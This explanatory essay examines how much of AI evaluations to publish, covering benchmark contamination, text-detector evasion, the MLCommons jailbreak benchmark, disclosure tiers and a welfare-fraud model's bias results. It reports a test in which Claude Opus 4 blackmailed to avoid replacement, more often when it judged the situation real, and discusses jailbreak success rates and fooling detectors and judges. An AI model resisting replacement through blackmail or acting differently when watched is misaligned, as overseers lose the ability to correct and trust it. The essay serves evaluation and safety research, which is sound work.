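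The same openness makes later scores harder to trust. Suppose a model that answers 58% of such questions truthfully has memorised the right answers to 400 of the 817. It gets those 400 right and 58% of the remaining 417, or about 242, for a score of 79%. On new questions it would still score 58%. An evaluator can check for memorisation by writing new questions about other misconceptions, or avoid it by using a held-out test set.

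Publishing the questions makes this damage possible, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. Ordinary access to a model can't cause it. The damage affects the measurement, not the public directly. Someone who wants to deceive people gains almost nothing from the list, because people already repeat popular misconceptions, and anyone who wants a false article can ask a chatbot for one without consulting a benchmark.

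### Detectors and watermarks for AI-written text

A teacher or a newspaper can use a public detector to check where a text came from, but a deceiver can also use it to revise a text until it passes. Some detectors look for general signs of machine writing, and others look for a watermark, a slight pattern in word choice that the developer builds into its own model's output. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software with the right key can find it.

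OpenAI has tried both openness and secrecy. In 2023 it released a general detector of AI-written text, partly to get feedback. According to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*, the company acknowledged from the start that the tool could confidently identify only 26% of AI-written text, and later withdrew it because of its accuracy. Since it missed about three texts in four, most people passing off AI text as their own wouldn't have needed to revise it. But because this weakness was public, teachers had reason not to rely on the tool.

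OpenAI also built a watermark detector but didn't release it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) recounts that the company confirmed this in August 2024, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI described the detector as very accurate and resistant to light rewording, but said heavier rewriting made it trivial to evade. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces another of OpenAI's reasons, that the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. The same post mentions Google's May 2024 announcement of a watermark for generated text and video.

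Some of OpenAI's concerns have little to do with attackers. Even a very accurate detector wrongly flags many essays if it is used on enough of them. Times Higher Education reports that universities had used a rival detector from Turnitin to check 65 million essays in three months. If students had written all of those essays themselves, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would have wrongly flagged 65,000 of them. But outsiders can't test how accurate an unreleased detector is or which writers it wrongly flags, so nobody outside OpenAI could check its claims about its watermark.

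A deceiver may not need the detector to evade it. *EASE* (Zhou, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on the model producing the text and gets no feedback from any detector. It consistently reduced detection across three language models and several detectors, with almost no loss of quality. The method requires control over how the model generates text, which somebody running an open-weight model has but an ordinary chatbot user may not. A public detector is more useful to the ordinary user, because it confirms that a particular text will pass. Publishing a detector therefore mainly helps amateurs, and limiting how many versions of a text one account can check would make evasion harder for them.

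European rules now favour making detectors available. The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act apply from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code for meeting them. Systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Under the code, developers make a detection tool available for the content their systems generate. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that they must make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027, for example through a public interface or a shared detector. A developer that signs the code will find it hard to do as OpenAI did and keep a working detector to itself.

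Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone has taken editorial responsibility. Unlabelled text can therefore still be AI-written.

### Why people harmed by bias should see the details

Publishing a flaw in a bias test is usually less dangerous than publishing a flaw in a safeguard against weapons or cyberattacks. Anyone can write a hateful sentence, so in the attacker-gain estimate, an attacker is already likely to succeed without the publication. One extra post does far less harm than one working weapon, and a platform can delete it. The risk is greater when someone produces deceptive text in bulk, or when a company hides unfairness in a system that makes decisions about millions of people, though in the second case secrecy benefits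 the company.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used the risk of fraud to justify withholding bias results. It uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, the government refused to publish trial results because fraudsters could use them. Campaigners obtained a fairness analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. But according to Tech Monitor, the DWP had redacted the findings on how age, disability and nationality affected the system, again citing the risk of fraud. Claimants could therefore learn that the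 model treated some groups differently, but not whether their own group was affected.

The department's fear has some basis, since a fraudster who knew that the model often flagged a certain group could pretend to belong to another. Yet DWP's *UC Advances Model* (July 2025) disclosed results by age and nationality. The model referred non-UK nationals to staff for checks more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected the referred requests at equivalent rates. It also made more referrals for some age groups than for people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those referrals proved correct. The department kept the model in use and promised to retrain it.

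Honest people in one group can be checked more often than those in another even when staff reject the same share of referrals from both. Suppose the model refers 10% of one group's requests and 5% of another's, and half of the referrals in each group turn out to be fraudulent. Staff then needlessly check 5% of the first group's requests, compared with 2.5% of the second's. People in the first group can point to this difference only if they know both the referral rates and the rejection rates.

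The report also disclosed that age was the only legally protected characteristic in DWP's analysis, because too few of the people whose requests the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. A claimant worried about racial bias could at least see that DWP hadn't tested for it.

Some details of the same department's fraud controls remain secret. In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals over freedom of information, allowed DWP to withhold parts of five data protection assessments. DWP said that these documents described the specific data it used, its techniques and its controls. The tribunal dismissed the appeal even though it gave DWP's opinion no significant weight and noted that neither of two large frauds presented as examples appeared to involve knowledge of how DWP processed data. In one of them, a gang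 resubmitted rejected claims until DWP accepted them.

A list of the data that triggers a check could help someone avoid a check when making a false claim. Referral and error rates by group would help that person much less, and claimants need those rates to show that the model treats people unfairly.

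## Publishing a benchmark while keeping its tests secret

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI models. Publishing all of it can ruin it even if no attacker reads it, because developers may train later models on the questions. This can happen to a public collection of jailbreak prompts as well as to TruthfulQA. In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tried to avoid the problem by publishing jailbreak results for eight named models while keeping the attacks secret.

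### How scores rise without better safety

Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination, and it can raise a model's score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on six maths and science tests. A copy trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5%. Another, trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of the test questions, averaged 53.3%, despite seeing slightly fewer examples overall.

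Training a model to refuse 500 published jailbreak prompts makes it slightly safer, but people read its score on those prompts as an estimate of how it handles harmful requests in general. If the model still answers 20% of similar requests that it hasn't seen, a reported failure rate of zero is badly wrong.

A developer may not notice contamination. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that it looks exactly like real improvement in the measurements developers take during training, and that telling the two apart requires new or withheld questions. An agent with web access may also find a published answer while it is taking the test, so even a model trained before the answer was published can benefit. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this kind of problem inference-time contamination.

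When models have trained on a benchmark's questions, their ranking may remain more reliable than their scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) explains that if every model has memorised a test to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. A buyer choosing between two models may then still pick the safer one, but can't tell from the scores whether it is safe enough. The ranking also becomes unreliable if only one developer trained on the questions.

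Publishing the scoring system causes a similar problem. Many benchmarks use another AI model, often called a judge, to decide whether each answer is harmful. Suppose the judge misses one harmful answer in six, and a developer installs a copy of it as a filter. If the developer's model produces 600 harmful answers, the filter blocks 500 and lets 100 through to users. The benchmark's judge misses the same 100 because it is identical to the filter, so the product gets a perfect score.

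McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, score both problems as risks. They multiply a risk's severity by its likelihood, which they set at 1 until a benchmark's owners take precautions against it. Letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting the runs reduces the likelihood to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24. These numbers are expert guesses. When five reviewers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of 196 possible precautions. McGregor and at least three of his co-authors also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which follows much of their advice.

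### Open, held-out and regenerated tests

*JailbreakBench* (2024), by contrast, publicly archives the prompts behind each attack, with the models' responses, so that other researchers can repeat results and compare new attacks and defences with old ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that jailbreak researchers had hesitated to release such material because of possible misuse, but suggests that developers could train models on it to resist jailbreaks. That would be a good use of the archive, but the archive would then no longer be a valid test of those models.

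The usual compromise is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, has about 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for its official test. Scale AI's *Fortress*, which tests safeguards against weapons, terrorism and crime, has more than 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public. If the two parts are equally difficult, comparing a model's results on them also helps detect contamination. A model that fails on 5% of the public prompts and 20% of the private ones was probably trained on some of the public ones.

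Maintainers can also require people to apply for access to the questions, or keep replacing the questions. Rewording the old ones doesn't reliably help, so a maintainer probably has to write new questions about different things. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an earlier test of twenty ways to update a benchmark, using five question sets and ten models. No method that preserved the questions' meaning gave a significant improvement across all five sets.

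McGregor and colleagues concede that researchers may make faster progress with a benchmark they can download. They want to keep private only the benchmarks that people use to decide whether a product is safe.

### What MLCommons tested

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems, three small and five large. They started with 264 plainly harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, such as violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons. They sent each system the original requests, then versions altered by known jailbreak techniques. They ran twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because the judge couldn't score the other one properly.

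The systems gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the altered ones. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. The gap varied widely by kind of harm. For violent crime, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and for weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. A buyer who saw only the results for plain requests would have thought the safeguards were strongest against the kinds of harm where the attacks weakened them most.

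The averages also obscure differences between systems. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three small systems, but three of the large ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain this. Those systems may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or given unsafe answers that the judge missed.

The table shows how much of this work MLCommons made public.

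| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Each named system's overall grade and gap; rates by kind of harm and type of attack, pooled across systems | Each system's rates by kind of harm and type of attack | MLCommons can't yet give margins of error |
| Attacks | The categories covered and how MLCommons chose the attacks | The specific attacks, their settings, the finished prompts and the code | Attackers could use them, and developers could train on them |
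| Original requests | Their number, source and selection method | Which attacks MLCommons applied to which requests | Developers could prepare for those combinations |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions and thresholds | Developers could tune systems to please it |
| Records | None | Responses, human labels and scores | Reviewers need them, but they include attack material |

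MLCommons had tried each attack in a range of settings against three models and kept the settings that worked best. Publishing those settings would save an attacker that work, even though the attacks themselves all came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions.

MLCommons also left out closed models, partly to keep the prompts secret. The developers of these models can see every question sent to them and could keep a copy. The benchmark therefore omits the most widely used commercial chatbots, although MLCommons plans to add closed systems in later versions.

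The protection is incomplete because the 264 original requests come from AILuminate's public practice set, so a developer may already have trained a model to refuse them. MLCommons intends to use requests from the private set in future.

### Margins of error

Before releasing the results, MLCommons consulted its members and outside experts. It adopted one member organisation's proposed rule that results for a named system on a particular kind of harm should come with margins of error. The rule protects developers from unfair accusations and buyers from false reassurance.

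With only 24 requests for each kind of harm, the margins of error would be wide. If a system gave unsafe answers to two of the 24 plain requests, its measured rate would be 8.3%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 26%. A rival with a measured rate of 17% could easily be just as safe. Attacking each request in eleven ways produces more answers, but they still come from only 24 requests, and a system that handles one version of a request badly may well handle the others badly too.

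The judge's mistakes add uncertainty that such an interval leaves out. Maple and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers on 859 answers and found that it passed 16.4% of the answers humans labeled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they labeled safe. Most of the human labels came from a single reviewer, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the reviewer's. The judge also returns only a yes or no, with no measure of confidence.

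The 37.9% doesn't fit the main result. A judge with that error rate would flag about 38% of answers even if every answer were safe, yet it flagged only 18.65% of the answers under attack. It must therefore flag safe answers less often on the benchmark than it did on the 859, perhaps because the benchmark produces more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. Nobody can use the published error rates to correct the 18.65%, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough for comparing systems, though its errors may not affect every system equally.

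The rule about margins is sensible, but MLCommons applied it only to the most detailed results. The pooled rates for each kind of harm have no margins either, and the baseline for violent crime was calculated from only three unsafe answers out of 192. The rule could also become a permanent excuse for withholding results if the measurements never improve. MLCommons says it will publish more once it can report margins, but it has set no date.

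### Weapons, child exploitation and irreversible decisions

MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged each one by the worst harm that could realistically follow. The earlier estimate of attackers' gain instead weights damage by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 million in damage counts as $1,000. Under MLCommons' approach, it counts as $1 million. Applied strictly, that approach would justify withholding almost anything about weapons, since someone can usually think of a terrible outcome. MLCommons was less strict and published the pooled rate for weapons.

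It doesn't expect to publish anything more detailed about weapons, even with margins of error. The worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge holds many attackers back. They could use a table showing which system gave the most unsafe answers about weapons to decide which one to ask.

MLCommons examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. But it expects to publish each system's results in this category once it can give margins of error. Child-safety experts had advised that organisations responding to this abuse would find the results valuable. Offenders could also use them to choose a system, so the case for publishing depends on these organisations being able to act on the results, such as by pressing a developer to fix the worst system.

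In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, named the systems whose safeguards were easiest to break across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI says finding one would cost more than $14,200. The announcement did not include the working prompts.

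Both decisions may be reasonable. FAR.AI tested hosted systems, whose developers can strengthen safeguards after bad publicity. Developers can't do this for released copies of the open-weight systems MLCommons tested. FAR.AI also used more than 60 publicly documented techniques, so attackers could have made a similar comparison themselves, though fewer would have thought to try.

### Whether an outsider can check the claim

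Anyone can download the eight systems and the public practice prompts, read the scoring rules and run a similar test. But without MLCommons's attacks and judge, they can't reproduce the 18.65% result. If they get 30%, they won't know whether MLCommons made a mistake or their own attacks were stronger.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any unofficial results from the benchmark suite, including results from the practice prompts. This stops companies from advertising a good practice score as if it were an official grade, but it also seems to stop researchers from publishing practice-prompt results that show an official grade is wrong. MLCommons could protect its reputation just as well by requiring people to label such results unofficial.

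When a benchmark's tests are secret, outsiders cannot detect some of its errors. MLCommons tested Qwen 2.5 7B but had also used it to generate the prompts for one attack and to choose the attacks' settings. This may have made the model look less safe than it was. Maple and colleagues found the overlap after running the tests and reported it. They calculated that removing the affected attack would lower the model's unsafe rate *R* by at most (1 − *R*)/10, or six percentage points if *R* were 40%, and that its grade would stay the same. An outsider could check the formula but could not have discovered the overlap, because the attack's identity is secret.

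Authorised reviewers could find such problems, so it matters who chooses the reviewers. Maple and colleagues promise access to authorised auditors and trusted researchers but don't say how someone qualifies, and MLCommons holds the evidence. The only review they report so far is by a member organisation, which looked at how MLCommons had implemented the attacks. People from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA co-authored the benchmark, and two of the tested systems are Google's. A reviewer chosen by somebody outside the consortium would be better placed to rule out favouritism, though these ties don't suggest there was any.

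Developers have more chances than outsiders to study how a benchmark is scored. Companies prepare for AILuminate's official safety benchmark with an online practice test that uses the same private judge. A company with unlimited practice runs might gradually learn what the judge accepts, so practice runs need to be capped even when the judge is secret.

### Whether coarse results still identify the weakest system

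MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gave results for 39 systems without naming them. Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35, which showed that the problem was common, but a buyer couldn't use the results to choose a product. Version 1.0 names the systems it tests, so anyone can see which did worst overall.

Readers can also use the overall results to guess at the details MLCommons withheld. The pooled unsafe rate for weapons was 17.85%, so if each system received the same number of prompts, the eight individual rates add up to about 143 percentage points. If a reader guesses from the overall results that the five large systems averaged 8%, those systems account for 40 points. That leaves about 103 points for the three small systems, an average of about 34%. The guess could be wrong, because a system that is weak overall may be strong on weapons, but it would be good enough for an attacker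 to choose where to start.

An attacker hardly needs the hint when the models are open-weight, since they can try all eight in private. The missing details probably matter more to a business that wants the model least likely to help with a particular crime and can't afford to test all eight. Withholding the details would give more protection in a benchmark of hosted chatbots, where an attacker might lose an account with each failed attempt.

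### Models trained on published evaluations

Developers collect much of the public internet as training data, so later models, as well as human readers, may learn from an evaluation paper how people test models and what they consider suspicious. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this with contamination on a larger scale. Ordinary contamination means that a model has seen particular test questions during training. The essay warns that a model with harmful aims could learn from descriptions of past failures how to look safe, whatever questions testers ask.

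The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 6.5% of cases when it concluded that it was in a test, and in 55.1% when it concluded that the situation was real. This is a good reason to worry about models that recognise tests, but it doesn't show that they learn to recognise them from published research. A made-up scenario may look artificial even to a model that has never encountered a paper about testing. To investigate, a developer could train two small models on the same data, with safety evaluations removed for one of them, and compare the two on new tests.

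One proposed remedy is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that authors put in a document so that developers can find the document and leave it out of their training data. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on a copy. The method relies on developers to do the filtering, and it doesn't catch a news story or forum post that describes the research without copying the string.

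Authors can also share sensitive evaluations only with vetted researchers. This prevents more leakage, but it would slow down safety research because fewer people could check a test or build on it. The LessWrong essay itself praises open research for encouraging innovation and accountability. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues that researchers need to release evaluation data in as much detail as possible, down to individual questions. It cites OpenAI's finding that recorded conversations can often replace simulated environments when testing agents, even when the recordings come from a noisy collection such as WildChat.

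The evidence that models learn from published research how to evade tests is too weak to justify restricting whole papers. Authors can add a canary string with very little effort, and they can withhold some test questions, as they would to prevent ordinary contamination. Withheld questions help less if a model has learned to recognise tests in general, so evaluators should also make some tests resemble ordinary use as closely as they can.

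## Deciding who sees what: the proposed disclosure tiers

MLCommons decided for itself which parts of its benchmark to publish and which to keep for authorised reviewers. Several groups have proposed general rules for such decisions, and most of these proposals use disclosure tiers, which match each class of information to the people allowed to see it. They add a tier between the public and the developer for trusted outsiders, who can use details that would be dangerous to publish. The proposals are vague about who belongs in this tier and who picks them, although both matter a great deal.

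### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts 18 kinds of information from a biology evaluation into three tiers. The recommendations came out of expert discussions and reflect the thinking of the Forum's member companies, so developers helped shape the recommendations for reporting on their own models. An asterisk marks information that may belong in a different tier, depending on the results.

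| Tier | Who may see it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; general method; full method for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; how evaluators enhanced the model\* |
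| Private | The developer and others who need the information to act, such as the evaluator or a national security agency | Specific weaknesses\*; training data; private datasets |

A public report would include the study's research question, the branch of biology it covered, and its method (a benchmark, a red team or a controlled trial). If people took part, it would describe their expertise and how well they did, because a model's score means little without a human baseline. Evaluators would report results on public benchmarks in full. For private benchmarks they would give only a summary, such as the model's accuracy and the overall level of risk before and after safeguards.

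Trusted networks would also get the full threat model, which for biology describes how an attacker might use AI to cause harm, though the Forum wants the worst threat models to stay mostly private. Methods would go to trusted networks if they involve hazardous material or if the evaluators built the test themselves. The private tier covers the data developers use to make a model better at biology benchmarks, although a developer may announce that it left out a topic such as virology. It also covers private test sets, which evaluators can sometimes share with other developers.

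Eight of the 18 kinds of information have an asterisk, and the name of the tested model shows why. Naming the model is normally good practice, since nobody can repeat a test on an unnamed model. But if the model gives dangerous answers and has poor safeguards, the name tells attackers which one to use. The Forum's advice is inconsistent. It wants evaluators to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. Elsewhere it says they shouldn't publish the name if the model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both pieces of advice apply to a publicly available model with such a weakness. Its developer can avoid the contradiction by fixing the weakness before the name is published, but only if the model is hosted rather than open-weight.

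A specific weakness can leave the private tier once the developer has patched it or after a preset time (the Forum's example is 12 months). Without a time limit, a developer could keep a weakness secret forever by never fixing it. Twelve months is generous for a hosted chatbot, but it is arbitrary for an open-weight model because faulty copies may stay in use much longer. The Forum does not say when the 12 months start or whether a weakness that nobody has fixed should still leave the private tier when they end.

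### The argument over enhanced models

Evaluators often train a model further or give it extra tools before testing it, to find out the most a skilled user could get it to do. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted the details of these methods made public, but there wasn't enough agreement, so the Forum put the details in the trusted tier.

There are good arguments both for and against describing how evaluators enhanced a model. A finding that a model can't plan a dangerous experiment is much more convincing after a thousand hours of enhancement than after ten, and readers can't judge it without knowing the effort. But a full description also gives attackers instructions for making the model more dangerous. The Forum suggests that evaluators could publish the number of hours and general principles, such as the use of tools. Readers could then judge how hard the evaluators tried, though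 not whether they tried the right things.

Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim, and the details are fairly harmless if it is true. But when a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Although each rule makes sense by itself, following both would make a short report a sign of a bad result.

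### Other ways to divide the information

The system-card proposal of September 2025 covers finished products rather than biology tests. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, at the software company Red Hat, sum it up as "open design and closed exploit details". The public would see the system's design, the evaluation methods, the general hazards and who is responsible for them. Red-team prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing the safeguards would go only to "trusted channels".

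They illustrate this with an invented health chatbot that users trick into giving dangerous medical advice. The company gives the hazard an identifier, as security researchers do with software flaws, and fixes it. The next public version of the card names the general type of hazard and the safeguards that changed, while a link to the full incident report is for internal use. Software would generate the internal and public cards from the same records. This saves work, but the software would also collect the filter thresholds, so one wrong setting could publish them.

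Outside evaluators need much more than a system card. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for them:

- Black-box evaluators can query the model, read its chain of thought, switch the classifiers off and try a version without refusal training. They also get a description of the safeguards and figures for how well these work.
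- Grey-box evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data, see how the classifiers responded to each message, and read a detailed account of the developer's own test methods.
- White-box evaluators can also inspect the model's internal activity and the classifiers themselves. They get the filter thresholds, the developer's attack prompts and its full internal reports.

Charnock and colleagues think black-box access might be enough for evaluating a minor update, and grey-box access for a significant jump in ability. White-box access would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation, but they found no case of outside evaluators having it for a closed model. They want evaluators to have at least 20 working days, whereas the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

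In March 2026, Failure-First, a project that tests AI models for weaknesses, published its own framework on its website for disclosing attacks that researchers find with automated tools. The framework has six tiers, numbered 0 to 5, although Failure-First calls it a five-tier framework. Researchers first write down what they will test and how they plan to disclose the results. They publish general findings at once, but give providers 30 days' notice before publishing a detailed method and 90 days before publishing results for a particular model. They hold back working attacks and review that decision every six months. They don't keep anything that makes the harmful content itself worse. A score from 0 to 12 helps to set the tier, but Failure-First concedes that the score is a judgement and that another assessor might choose differently. The framework is based on one project's experience with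 one automated system.

| Scheme | Who gets the restricted details | Who decides | What expires | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum tiers | Agencies, trusted researchers, developers, vendors | In practice, whoever holds the results | Secrecy about a weakness, after a fix or a preset time | None |
| System cards | "Trusted channels", left undefined | The vendor | Secrecy about the type of hazard, after a fix | None |
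| Access levels | Outside evaluators | The developer | The evaluator's access, through temporary accounts | None |
| Failure-First | The affected provider, and regulators with the authority to demand them | The researcher | Notice periods; six-monthly review of held attacks | None |

All four proposals leave the decision to whoever already has the information. Developers and vendors have a reason to withhold too much, while Failure-First leaves the decision to researchers, who have a reason to publish too much if they want credit for a discovery. A researcher whose request is refused can complain only to the company that refused it, and a provider that needs more than 90 days can only ask the researcher to wait. Failure-First does at least set dates by which withheld information must be reviewed. The Forum mentions dates only for weaknesses, and only as an example.

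### Ten items from one evaluation

Suppose a developer tests a classifier that should block questions about biological weapons. Red-teamers spend 400 hours on it and send 200 attack prompts. Six get through, an attack success rate of 3%. Five of the six belong to the same family of jailbreaks, which the developer hasn't blocked yet.

The table shows where ten items from this test would go. Nobody designed the schemes for exactly this case, so some entries are only the nearest match. The last column gives the lowest level at which an outside evaluator would see the item.

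| Item | Forum tiers | System cards | Access levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (3%) | Public, perhaps only after a fix | Public | Black-box |
| Hours of testing (400) | Public | Public | Grey-box |
| Attack family | Private until fixed | Public after a fix | Black-box |
| One sample prompt, made safe | Public | Trusted channels | White-box |
| Scoring rubric | Public in outline, details to trusted networks | Public | Grey-box |
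| Design of the filter layers | No entry | Public | Black-box |
| All 200 prompts | Private | Trusted channels | White-box |
| Block threshold | No entry | Trusted channels | White-box |
| Working jailbreak | Private until fixed | Trusted channels | White-box |
| Classifier weights | No entry | No entry | White-box |

Some of the disagreements are only apparent, because the access levels cover what evaluators see before release, not what the public sees afterwards. Charnock and colleagues would give every evaluator the success rate, and the developer could still publish it. The Forum might delay publication, since it wants to hold back findings that point to an exploitable weakness until someone fixes it. Delaying the success rate would protect very little, because an attacker who reads "3%" learns that the classifier sometimes fails, which is true of every classifier.

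The Forum's entry for the hours of testing comes from its advice on enhanced models, where it would publish the effort but not the technique. The system-card paper would publish the hours as part of the evaluation method. Charnock and colleagues reserve detailed descriptions of the developer's methods for grey-box evaluators, but that restriction seems unnecessary for a single number.

The schemes disagree more seriously about who should learn the attack family. The Forum wants almost no one to see a named model together with a method of exploiting it, because it is worried about biological weapons. Sidhpurwala and colleagues are thinking of businesses that buy AI products and need to know what went wrong. They name the type of hazard, but in their example they do so after the fix. Charnock and colleagues include known vulnerabilities in the minimum information evaluators should get, so that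 a team with only 20 days doesn't spend ten of them finding what the developer already knows. All three could be right about this jailbreak if evaluators learn the family now and customers learn it after the fix.

The proposals probably conflict less than they seem to over the sample prompt. The Forum asks for an example with the dangerous details removed. The system-card proposal restricts "red-team prompts" without considering a harmless version, and the access levels group all attack prompts together. If the developer can make a prompt safe without making it meaningless, publishing it does little harm and shows readers what the test was like.

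Whether a scoring rubric is safe to publish depends more on the subject of the test than on the disclosure scheme. A rubric for hate speech might say that an answer fails if it insults a group, but a rubric for biological weapons may list the technical details that a useful answer would contain, so it is itself a partial answer. The Forum therefore separates the general rule from the dangerous details. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who are not writing about a particular subject, would publish evaluation methods. Grey-box evaluators need the detailed rubric to check whether the developer scored its own test fairly.

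The Forum has no entry for the filter design, the block threshold or the classifier weights, because its brief covers what models know and can do, not the safeguards around them. A developer could follow the brief closely and either publish or withhold all three. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish the design, because they say openness helped people find more flaws in open-source software and fix them sooner. Black-box evaluators would also see the design.

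Charnock and colleagues contradict themselves on filter thresholds. They put thresholds in the middle group when they sort information by sensitivity, but reserve them for white-box evaluators when they define the access levels. The middle group seems better, because a leaked threshold is easy to replace and evaluators who know the threshold can check whether it is strict enough.

Someone with a copy of the classifier's weights could practise attacking it in private, without being monitored or banned. White-box evaluators should be able to examine the weights on the developer's own machines, but few of them need their own copy.

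None of the schemes would publish all 200 prompts or the working jailbreak, but they differ on whether other companies should have them. The Frontier Model Forum's private tier is mainly for people who can act on a weakness in that one model, whereas "trusted channels" could include the developer's competitors. Those competitors need the jailbreak too if it works on their models. The Forum now seems to agree. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had been exchanging whole repositories of jailbreaks.

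### Leaks from the trusted group

Those repositories help defenders by collecting the weaknesses of several companies in one place, but a theft or leak would expose those weaknesses all at once.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each organisation in a trusted network has a 2% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 11% with six organisations (1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>) and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, but any plausible figure supports giving each item only to the people who will use it.

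Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries protect sensitive information they show to auditors. Auditors get temporary accounts that expire automatically, see only the files their task requires, and sometimes have to read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Logs record who opened each file. Non-disclosure agreements let a company sue anyone who reveals confidential information. AI developers can also keep the model and its classifiers on their own servers and let evaluators query them remotely.

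These precautions can't undo a leak, and some are hard to enforce. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry what they learned at one to the next. The precautions also take staff time, which a developer may not have in the weeks before a release. Standard terms and one person in charge of the evaluators would help.

A developer should also decide beforehand what it will do if each item leaks. It can replace a threshold the same day and write new prompts over a few months. It can't replace a leaked jailbreak, but it can fix the weakness the jailbreak exploits. A repository of patched jailbreaks is far less dangerous than one of jailbreaks that still work, so members could share an unpatched jailbreak only with the companies whose models it affects, and add it to the common repository once it is patched. The repository would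 still need protection, because close variants of a patched jailbreak might work.

### Researchers who can't get in

The trusted networks in the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 tiers include researchers and governments. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a much smaller group in operation. Six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have tried out sharing information under an agreement signed in March 2025. They may use what they receive for nine safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot check this.

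Beginning with a few companies makes sense because a leak is less likely, competition lawyers have fewer arrangements to check, and these companies can repair their own models. The Forum intends to bring in other frontier developers next and to explore sharing with governments.

It also warns against automatically requiring companies to report a problem to a regulator once they share it with other companies, because they would then share less. That is probably true, but without that requirement, six companies could know about a weakness common to all their products before any regulator does.

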